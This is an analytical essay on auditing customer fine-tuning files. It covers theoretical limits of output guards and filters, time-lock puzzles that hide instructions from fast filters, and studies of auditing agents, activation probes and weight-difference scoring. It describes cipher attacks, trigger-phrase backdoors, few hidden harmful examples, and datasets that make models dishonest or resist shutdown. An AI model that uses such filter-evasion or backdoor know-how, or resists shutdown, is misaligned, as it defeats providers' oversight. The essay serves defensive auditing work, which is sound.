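A language model with a maximum output length has a finite number of possible outputs, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists, and a guard could consult it. Amer and colleagues therefore say that an exact guard always exists for bounded outputs. But for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce a correct guard for every length limit. Such an algorithm would make the policy decidable, because anyone could check a string by generating the guard for its length and running it. This doesn't show that the guard for any particular limit is hard to build.

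Infinitely many mistakes may also be harmless in ordinary use, because nearly all of them could involve strings that nobody sees. For any pattern of use, some finite set of outputs accounts for, say, 99.9999% of what the model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in that set never lets through a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks at most one output in a million. Such a guard exists for every policy, though someone would have to work out which outputs in the set are permitted.

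A guard's average accuracy is less reassuring when someone is looking for its mistakes. Amer and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the expected loss per use by multiplying the probability that the user is an adversary, the probability that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and the smallest loss that would result. If one user in 10,000 is an adversary who succeeds 1% of the time, and each success causes at least $1 million in damage, the expected loss is at least $1 per use, however rarely the guard errs on ordinary outputs. They recommend that a policy specify an acceptable error rate for a particular use and adversary, rather than guarantee that a system will never produce a certain kind of output.

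Predicting harm is also harder than stopping it. No algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete a file, but a monitor that watches the program run can block the deletion when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions if it sees every action and can stop each one. In Harrison and colleagues' access-control systems, it is likewise easy to check whether the next command would leak a right, even though no algorithm can always predict whether some future command will.

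A provider that hosts a tuned model could use such a monitor to stop it from sending emails or deleting files, whatever it learned from the training data. The monitor is less useful when the harm is in the content of a reply. It can't block every reply, because replying is the model's normal function, so it would have to judge the text before delivering it, which is the same problem the guard has.

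### A finite file and 10^5,000 prompts

If a whole uploaded file counts as one string, it fits Amer and colleagues' framework, and the theorem applies to a whole-dataset audit as well as to a per-example filter. But providers limit file size (Microsoft's limit is 512 megabytes), so only finitely many uploads are possible, and undecidability can't rule out an exact audit.

In principle, a provider can audit a fine-tuning file by checking every case. Suppose it calls a file harmful if the tuned model would give a harmful reply to at least one prompt of 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read. Training ends after a set number of steps, so the provider can train the model, try every prompt and examine every reply. If the model chooses its words at random, the provider can examine all the replies it might give, because their length is also limited. The provider also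 needs a reliable way to judge each reply. If a reply contains a program, the provider has to limit how much of the program's running time it considers, because the halting problem applies to programs that can run indefinitely.

Nobody could test every prompt of 1,000 tokens, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, of them. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36, which is too few to cover even the 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens.

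A cleverer method might avoid trying every prompt, but it would also face limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a given transformer encoder accepts any text at all. Transformer encoders belong to the same family as today's language models, but they read a text and return a single verdict. For an idealised class of encoders, the question is undecidable. With a limit on the length of the text, it becomes decidable but is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If the problem states that limit compactly, as a number such as 1,000 instead of 1,000 marks, no method can be fast in every case.

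Real computers store each number with a fixed number of digits. Sälzer and colleagues found that this restriction also makes the question decidable, even for texts of any length, but answering it can still take too long to be practical. Their results describe the hardest encoders, so a particular model might be much easier to analyse. An auditor may also still find one harmful reply, which is enough to reject a file, but it is difficult to prove that there are none.

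Pérez-Acle has a similar result about programs with a deadline. Any checker that is always right about what programs do before the deadline must sometimes take about as long as running the program in isolation and watching it for the whole period. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers early, the program has time to do this before the deadline, so the prediction is wrong.

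For a fine-tuning provider, the closest equivalent to an isolated run is training the model and testing it before release. Pérez-Acle's theorem covers arbitrary programs, but fine-tuning runs one fixed procedure on different files, so a faster check might be possible. The theorem is still a reason not to assume that a clever enough analysis of the file could replace the test.

In practice, the provider can test only a sample of prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 draws a harmful reply, testing 3,000 random prompts will reveal the problem about 95% of the time. If the model gives harmful replies only to prompts containing one rare phrase, random testing will almost certainly miss the problem.

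### Filters that have to be fast

Ball and colleagues study filters that have limited time. Their theorems concern prompts and replies that carry hidden harmful content but that no filter of a certain kind can distinguish from innocent ones.

The main theorem is about a filter that reads prompts and runs much faster than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues consider this the natural case, since a provider with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead. The filter must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, or it could succeed by rejecting everything.

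The proof relies on time-lock puzzles. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that even many computers working together can't shorten. In the original design, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number. The creator has a shortcut because they know the two primes whose product is that large number. If solving the puzzle takes more time than the filter has but no more than the model has, the model can reach the hidden content while the filter can't detect it.

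Ball and colleagues prove other versions under different assumptions:

| What the filter reads | Cryptographic assumption | What the attacker needs from the model | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | No shared key | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts | One-way functions exist | A shared secret key | All polynomial-time filters |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption exists | A public key, which the filter may also know | All polynomial-time filters |
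| Prompts and replies | Time-lock puzzles exist | Not applicable, because the model itself hides the harm | All polynomial-time filters, including some slower than the model |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. "Polynomial-time" is the technical term for "fast" as used in query auditing. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle P versus NP. A quantum computer would break some time-lock puzzles, but newer ones rely on a problem that researchers expect to be hard for quantum computers.

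Each of these theorems shows only that at least one model defeats the filters. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, since it looks for puzzles in its prompts, solves them and follows the instructions it finds. But they argue that security flaws have often looked contrived until someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million.

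That history is a reason to take the theorems seriously, but they apply poorly to fine-tuning. A message hidden behind a puzzle in an uploaded file would do nothing unless training could solve the puzzle, and ordinary training has no step that does this. Someone would have to plant that ability in the base model, which the provider controls. The provider can also audit slowly. A fine-tuning job may take hours, and an audit that took as long would not have the time disadvantage that the main theorem depends on.

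### Undecidability and assembled harm are separate obstacles

Undecidability limits how well anyone can judge a single item, such as a program or a reply. Harm assembled from several items is a problem even for someone who can judge each item perfectly. For example, a file might contain a secret split into two shares, each a random bit. A per-example filter with an infallible judge that can solve the halting problem would still pass the file, because each share is harmless on its own.

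Judging the whole file in that case takes almost no computation, because the provider only has to compare the two bits. A file can therefore get past every per-example filter even when the whole file is trivial to judge. Conversely, a file with a single example containing one program has no examples to combine, but whether that program will ever do harm may be undecidable.

Papers on the limits of filters don't always distinguish these obstacles. Glukhov and colleagues present the combination of permitted outputs alongside their two theorems, as further evidence that censorship can't give guarantees. Neither theorem covers combination, so they support that argument with examples and the general principle that complex texts have simpler parts. Amer and colleagues explicitly exclude the combination of permitted outputs from their analysis, so their theorem doesn't prove that assembled harm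 is undetectable.

The obstacles do occur together in Harrison and colleagues' 1976 access-control systems. Each command can be harmless by itself while a series of commands causes a leak, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether such a series exists. The difficulty arises because the series has no maximum length and users can keep creating new users and files. One upload can't cause this difficulty because it has a fixed number of examples. A customer who may fine-tune the same model on an unlimited number of files is closer to the access-control case. But the provider can test the model after each upload instead of predicting every future one, just as an access-control system can check each command against the current table.

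## How well do audits of a whole dataset work in practice?

The theorems don't prevent a provider from building an audit that is imperfect but useful. An audit's value depends on its detection rate and its false positive rate. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured both rates for an AI agent, a language model that uses tools and decides what to do next.

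### How the auditing agent works

The agent examines a fine-tuning job after training but before the customer can use the tuned model. It has the customer's file, the tuned model and the base model. It can read any line of the file or ask for a summary of the whole file. A cheaper model writes the summary by reading the file in blocks of 100 lines, copying out anything suspicious, and then condensing these notes into one report.

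The agent can also send the same prompt to both models and compare the replies, or run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It can reword the test to match something it noticed in the file and write short programs, for example to decode text.

Rewording the test matters because a fixed set of questions misses a model that misbehaves only when a request takes a particular form. The agent can look for an odd pattern in the file, include it in a question, and check whether the tuned model reacts when the base model doesn't.

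Each audit ends with a written explanation and a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider blocks any job that scores at or above a chosen threshold. An audit with access to only the data and the two models took about 24 steps and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning jobs in the study.

Egler and colleagues ran 13 fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's service. Eight were harmful, including ones that taught the model to use a code, planted a trigger phrase or hid a few bad examples among many good ones. The five benign jobs included ones that used Alpaca's everyday instructions, protein data and text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. The auditing agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, audited each job 20 times with each set of tools, for 260 audits per set and over 1,400 in the whole study.

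OpenAI's moderation model flagged nothing in most of the harmful files. In the file where 1% of the examples were harmful, it flagged some harmless lines, including a reflection on death, but none of the harmful ones. In at least one of the eight jobs, the harm didn't come only from combining harmless examples. The file taught the model to write insecure code, and an expert could find the flaw in a single example.

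### What each tool adds

The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates:

| Tools | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harm test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and reworded test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, reworded test and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
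| All of these and programming | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent achieved almost nothing by asking questions alone, because it didn't know what to ask. Reading the data gave it ideas, which it could check with the reworded test. Summaries helped it find the few bad examples hidden in a large file. The hardest fine-tuning job to detect was one whose file contained only lists of numbers written by a badly behaved model.

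Extra tools also raised the scores of some benign jobs. Adding summaries to the reworded test cut the detection rate from 47.7% to 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but made little difference at 5%. A few high scores for benign jobs can therefore greatly change the detection rate at 1%.

### What a 1% false positive rate means

Five benign jobs were audited 20 times each, so a false positive rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 audits. With all the tools, the audits caught 90 of the 160 harmful cases at a threshold that allowed one false alarm, but only ten at a threshold that allowed none.

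Egler and colleagues also measured these rates on the same audits they used to set the threshold, so the threshold might perform differently on new jobs. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.03% and 5.4%. But the audits were repeated on only five jobs, so they give even less information about the variety of files that honest customers upload.

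Suppose the rates are nevertheless right, and a provider audits 100,000 uploads:

| Share of uploads that are harmful | Harmful uploads flagged | Harmless uploads flagged | Share of flagged uploads that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 562 of 1,000 | 990 of 99,000 | 36% |

If one upload in 1,000 is harmful, about 19 of every 20 flagged uploads come from customers who did nothing wrong, and the other 5% are harmful. That 5% would fall to 1% with a false positive rate of 5.4%, and rise to about two-thirds with a rate of 0.03%.

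Only 5% of the jobs flagged by the first check would be harmful, so a provider has reason not to reject them all automatically. It could instead send them to a second check. If that check caught 90% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, about a third of the jobs flagged twice would be harmful. The overall detection rate would fall from 56% to 51%. But this calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and an unusual but honest file may well look suspicious to both.

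### Repeated audits and stronger auditors

The agent can score the same job differently from one run to the next, partly because it may fix on the examples it reads first. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits of each job and gave the reports to a final auditor, which could read the full records and investigate further. When the auditors used only the data and questions to the models, this raised the detection rate with no false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. Ten audits at $1 each, plus the final one, would cost about a tenth as much as the average fine-tuning job.

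Repeating an audit helps less with harm that the agent usually misses. Even at a 5% false positive rate, the combined audits caught only 55.8% of harmful cases.

A better auditor model might catch more. Using only the data and questions, Sonnet 4 caught 20.3% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate, while OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open-weight model, gave benign jobs suitably low scores but couldn't get the harmful models to show harmful behavior. Anthropic's larger Opus 4 was unsuitable because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. A provider may need to relax such safeguards to use its strongest model as an auditor.

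The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than Sonnet 4 and would probably be better at decoding text and devising tests, but they still can't find evidence that isn't in the file. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong language models mostly found nothing wrong with one set of harmless preference pairs that weakened a model's safeguards.

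### Probes on a model's internal activity

A provider can also look inside the tuned model. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one such list, *h*₁, *h*₂, …, *h*ₘ, and calculates

*p* = *σ*(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*h*ₘ + *b*).

The function *σ* turns any total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training the probe on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

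Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, trained a probe on activations from several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Some versions had learned ordinary tasks, while others had learned to answer harmful requests written in cipher. On new requests, the probe was right more than 99% of the time overall. Its lowest accuracy was 96.8%, on a cipher absent from its training data. OpenAI's moderation model recognised almost none of the enciphered requests. A Claude model told to look for hidden messages recognised nearly all requests in most of the ciphers, but only 46% in one.

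The probe probably works because a model has to decode a request to answer it, so its activations reflect a meaning that the text conceals. But when Youstra and colleagues trained the probe only on ordinary text, it did poorly on unfamiliar codes. Adding one family of codes to the training data helped a great deal. They also found at least 100 independent patterns of activity that each distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so a probe that relies on one pattern could miss harm that shows up in another.

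The probe was not tested against people who knew about it and tried to avoid it, or against the kind of misuse that Davies and colleagues described, which uses only benign samples.

This probe checks requests while people are using the tuned model, so it can catch harm that an audit before release missed. To use it before release, the provider would have to supply requests that bring out the hidden behaviour, which is the same problem the auditing agent faces. Youstra and colleagues suggest two thresholds, where the provider would reject anything above the higher one and send anything between the two for further review.

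### Comparing the model before and after

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's and comparing the difference with the changes produced by known kinds of training. An auditor can do this without seeing the customer's file or querying the model.

First, they train some reference models only on compliance with harmful requests, and average the changes in their weights to get a harmful reference, *C*. They do the same for models trained on refusals and on ordinary tasks, and combine those two averages into a harmless reference, *N*. They then look for non-negative numbers *a* and *b* that make

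*a* × *C* + *b* × *N*

as close as possible to the change in the customer's model. The risk score is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, for example, the score is 0.25. That doesn't mean a quarter of the customer's examples were harmful, only that the change leans that far towards the harmful reference.

In four models with seven or eight billion parameters, the score correlated almost perfectly with the share of harmful examples in the training file. When 5% of a file was harmful, the method had a 0.995 chance of scoring a harmful model above a harmless one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It could also separate a model trained on compliant answers to harmful prompts from one trained on refusals of the same prompts. The score therefore reflects how the model learned to respond to those prompts, not just that it saw them.

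These files contained openly harmful answers, though, which a good per-example filter could also detect. Bao and colleagues then tested a different kind of harm, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce toxic text. The same ranking measure fell to 0.232, so the method usually rated the harmful models as safer than the harmless ones. Adding reference models with that kind of trigger raised the measure to 0.721. A provider can therefore use the method to look for kinds of harm it already knows, but a low score doesn't show that a model is safe. Training settings can also shift the scores, so a threshold that suits one customer's settings may not suit another's.

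*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares models' internal activity instead of their weights. In one experiment, the method detected training on harmful medical advice but gave no signal after training on a harmless legal persona or on random text. A check of the models' written output detected the harmful training only when at least 7.5% of the data was harmful. Bao and colleagues adapted CANARY and tested their version on their own harmful models, where its ranking scores were 0.66 to 0.73, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for their own method. Methods often do best on their inventors' tests, so a provider would need to compare them on its own customers' files.

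Comparing outputs also takes fairly little computing time. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the outputs of the base model and the fine-tuned model to find tasks that someone has poisoned. With the base model's outputs already stored and a shortlist of three suspect tasks, auditing another model took about 0.55 hours on one graphics processor, or 0.21 hours on a faster one. An ordinary quality check would have worked poorly as a replacement. On one task, writing verse, fine-tuning lowered output quality considerably, but poisoned models scored almost the same as clean ones.

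### Predicting what a file will teach

A provider that could predict a file's effects by reading it could reject or edit the file without creating a harmful model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of such predictions with more than 5,000 questions. Each question is whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will make one type of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception, significantly more common. To count, the increase must also exceed the changes that harmless fine-tuning usually causes in the same model.

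Leading AI models did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast, with ranking scores between 0.48 and 0.65. On a version of the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 51% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%, about the same as random guessing.

A more structured forecaster did better. An AI agent reads about 100 to 200 of the file's 1,000 examples and reports any harmful patterns. The forecaster then combines four numbers:

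- how strongly and consistently the file pushes the model towards the misbehaviour in question
- the file's strongest push towards any type of misbehaviour
- how often this misbehaviour appeared after earlier training runs
- how often the model misbehaves in this way before training

A simple statistical model learned from past cases how much weight to give each of the four numbers. Its ranking score was 0.801, and it was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. The second number mattered most, because a file that encourages one kind of misbehaviour often encourages others too. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when it received the same numbers, so most of the improvement came from the information in them. But the simple model gave much more realistic probabilities.

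Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to help a classifier decide which examples to remove from a set of 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. On multiple-choice tests, removing the flagged examples led to the least added misbehaviour, or tied for the least, in all four models. In longer open conversations with GPT-4.1, the difference was too small to be sure of. The whole benchmark measures misbehaviour through multiple-choice questions, so its accuracy figures may also overstate how well the forecasts predict behaviour in real use.

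### Files with surprising side effects

Even a careful reader will find very few signs of harm in some datasets. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident at Anthropic in which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. The effect was discovered only after the model's release. Researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, so Ye and colleagues used an automated search to create 6,575 more.

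Each dataset has about 150 examples and makes a small model more likely to show at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Many look as natural as real training data. In one dataset, the examples answer everyday questions, but the tuned model responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Most of the effects carried over to other models, and 72% of the datasets affected all five other models tested.

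Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets. Participants could read every example in a dataset before choosing one of the eight behaviours. In 63% of trials, the 21 participants who passed an attention check chose a behaviour that the dataset causes. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many of the datasets cause several behaviours. The best AI model was right 86% of the time.

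The 86% overstates the model's skill, because the model often answered "resisting shutdown", which about two-thirds of the datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time would have outscored the human experts. In 57% of trials, the model picked the specific behaviour that the search had aimed for, compared with 21% for the experts and 12.5% for guessing.

The forecasters also had the advantage of knowing that every dataset caused at least one of eight listed behaviours. A real auditor has no such list, and most uploads may have no harmful effect at all. But the search favoured datasets with surprising effects, so accidental side effects in customers' files may be easier to predict. The effects were often modest, and some didn't reappear when the researchers trained a model on the same data again.

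### What to do with honest jobs that weaken a model

In Egler and colleagues' study, some of the agent's false alarms had a real basis. The model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very coherent or useful. Training on Alpaca's everyday instructions can also weaken refusals, as earlier studies had found. Other alarms look more like mistakes. For example, the agent gave the protein job high risk scores because it mistook the data for false medical information.

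Whether the Kashmiri job was a false alarm depends on the purpose of the audit. The customer did nothing wrong, so an audit for malicious customers should clear the job, but an audit for unsafe models should flag it. A single risk score mixes the two, so a provider would do better to record separately how the tuned model behaves and whether the file suggests a deliberate attempt to cause harm.

When behaviour has worsened but nothing suggests bad intent, the provider could repair the model by adding a few examples of refusals to the data, as Guo and colleagues did, then training again and repeating the audit. The customer would still get a model that does the intended job. The second audit is essential because training on refusals of ordinary harmful requests might not remove a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. If the file looks suspicious, a person should review it before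 the provider offers any repair.

The provider also has to decide how much worse a model may become. Egler and colleagues note that a strong enough auditor can get even a benign model to produce something harmful, so one harmful reply is weak evidence against a model. The provider can ask the base model the same questions to see how much of the problem comes from fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues ignore changes no larger than those caused by harmless fine-tuning. That rule would be a mistake for refusals, because it would treat the damage that everyday instructions did to Llama 3.1 as normal and let the model through. The provider instead needs a fixed limit for refusals that applies to every tuned model, whatever the customer intended.

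Repair also makes false alarms less disruptive. If one upload in 1,000 is harmful and the audit wrongly flags 1% of the rest, automatic rejection would reject 999 harmless uploads in every 100,000. With repair and a second audit, most of those uploads might be delayed by only a few hours.
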